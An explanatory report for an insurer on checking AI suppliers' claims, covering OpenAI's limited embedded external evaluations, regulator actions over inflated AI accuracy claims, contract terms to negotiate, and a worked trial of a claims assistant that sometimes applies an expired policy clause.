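OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting this month, to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can read raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, and will send an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

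Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting.

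In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

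These reports can show a customer whether well-informed outsiders agree with a developer about severe risks, and how much those outsiders had to leave out. Transluce is reviewing the tests behind the alignment results in OpenAI's system cards, so its report could also help customers decide how far to trust those results. None of the evaluators is checking customer-specific tasks, such as whether a model applies the right version of an insurance clause.

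### When regulators act on false claims

Regulators have punished some AI suppliers for making unsupported claims, mostly when the claims were specific enough to check. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy. Workado had trained the tool mainly on academic writing. The settlement requires the company to have and keep reliable evidence for future accuracy claims.

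DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

A Texas case is closer to the insurer's position because the customers were organisations. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general concluded in 2024 that such figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such measure it advertises. The definition matters because a supplier can lower the rate by narrowing what counts as "severe".

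The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has acted against companies that misdescribed what their AI did. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 for saying that it used clients' data in its predictions when it did not. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, but did not fine the company. Presto had said, among other things, that the system removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders needed human help.

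These cases give a deployer limited protection. They are slow and rarely compensate business customers, and a word like "explainable" is hard to prove false. Supply contracts also often state that the customer did not rely on anything outside the contract, which can make a brochure useless in a dispute. The insurer should therefore have any claim that matters written into the contract, along with the method for measuring it.

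### Terms worth asking for

The supplier will have good reasons to refuse some requests, so it helps to have a fallback ready.

| Term | What to ask for | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version notice | 30 days' warning before a change to the model, embedding model or system prompt, with both versions available for testing | Urgent security fixes can't wait, and running old versions costs money | Immediate fixes allowed, with notice within two days |
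| Log export | The assembled input, retrieved passages, versions and output for each request, in a format that other software can read | The input includes the supplier's confidential prompt | The supplier keeps that part sealed and releases it to an agreed expert or a court |
| Test access | Permission to run test cases and a test account with the live settings | Competitors could copy the product, and heavy testing slows the service | A limit on the number of tests and on publishing the results |
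| Incident notice | Warning of wrong answers, security breaches and logging faults, with the dates affected | Early details could help attackers | Confidential notice, with technical details after the fix |
| Deletion evidence | A dated record for files, indexes, caches, memories and backups | Removing one customer's data from shared backups is impractical | A fixed date on which the backups expire |
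| Audit rights | Access to records, staff and premises | Shared systems hold other customers' data | An independent auditor inspects and reports to the customer |

After the Copilot case, the insurer should make sure that incident notice covers logging faults the supplier has already repaired.

The insurer has to rely partly on the supplier's word that a file has been deleted. It can test the searchable copy by deleting a file that contains an invented word and asking the system about that word the next day, but it has no similar test for backups.

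Financial firms have more bargaining power over audit rights than most customers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions must give financial firms, including most insurers, rights of access, inspection and audit. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. UK supervisors expect similar terms for important outsourcing. A large provider may still offer a small insurer only its standard contract, and the insurer then has to decide which uses that contract is good enough for.

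### An offer to the insurer

Suppose a supplier offers the insurer a claims assistant described as "explainable, auditable, grounded in your data, under your control and built on an open model". The supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and states in its brochure that 98% of answers are grounded. The insurer asks for the supporting documents and a short trial.

The 98% comes from 500 test answers, and the supplier's own AI judge marked ten of them as unsupported. With a sample of that size, the true rate of unsupported answers could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%, even if the judge made no mistakes. At 2%, an insurer that sends 20,000 letters a year would send 400 with an unsupported statement unless handlers caught them. The figure also doesn't cover the insurer's actual problem, because a letter that correctly cites an expired clause counts as grounded. So the insurer loads both versions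 of clause 4 and runs its dated cases ten times each. The assistant applies the 30-day limit in three of the ten runs for the home that was empty for 45 days in February.

Next, a member of staff who did not see the trial tries to reconstruct one of those three drafts from the exported log. The log records the user, the time and the name of the policy file, but not the passage or its version. The supplier keeps the passages on its own servers for 30 days, then deletes them. The narrow claim to be auditable is true, but the insurer could not have used this product to investigate the letter of 3 March.

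The explanation panel lists the vacancy period as the main reason for the refusal. When the insurer changes the period from 45 days to 20, the assistant recommends payment in all ten runs, so the vacancy period does affect the result. But the panel doesn't show which limit the assistant compared it with, and the assistant used the wrong one.

A deleted test file disappears from search within an hour, and the supplier agrees in writing that its backups expire after 35 days. The insurer can accept that. The base model is open, as promised, but the supplier fine-tuned it and keeps both the adapter and the search software private. If the supplier went out of business, the insurer could download the base model but would not have the product it had been using. The certificate is genuine, but it covers only the supplier's older document-search service.

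The insurer could reasonably buy the assistant now to summarise correspondence, because a handler can compare each summary with the letter. Before using the assistant to draft refusals, the insurer should require the supplier to make it choose clauses by date of loss and export the passages and versions behind every draft. The insurer should then rerun the February case many more than ten times.
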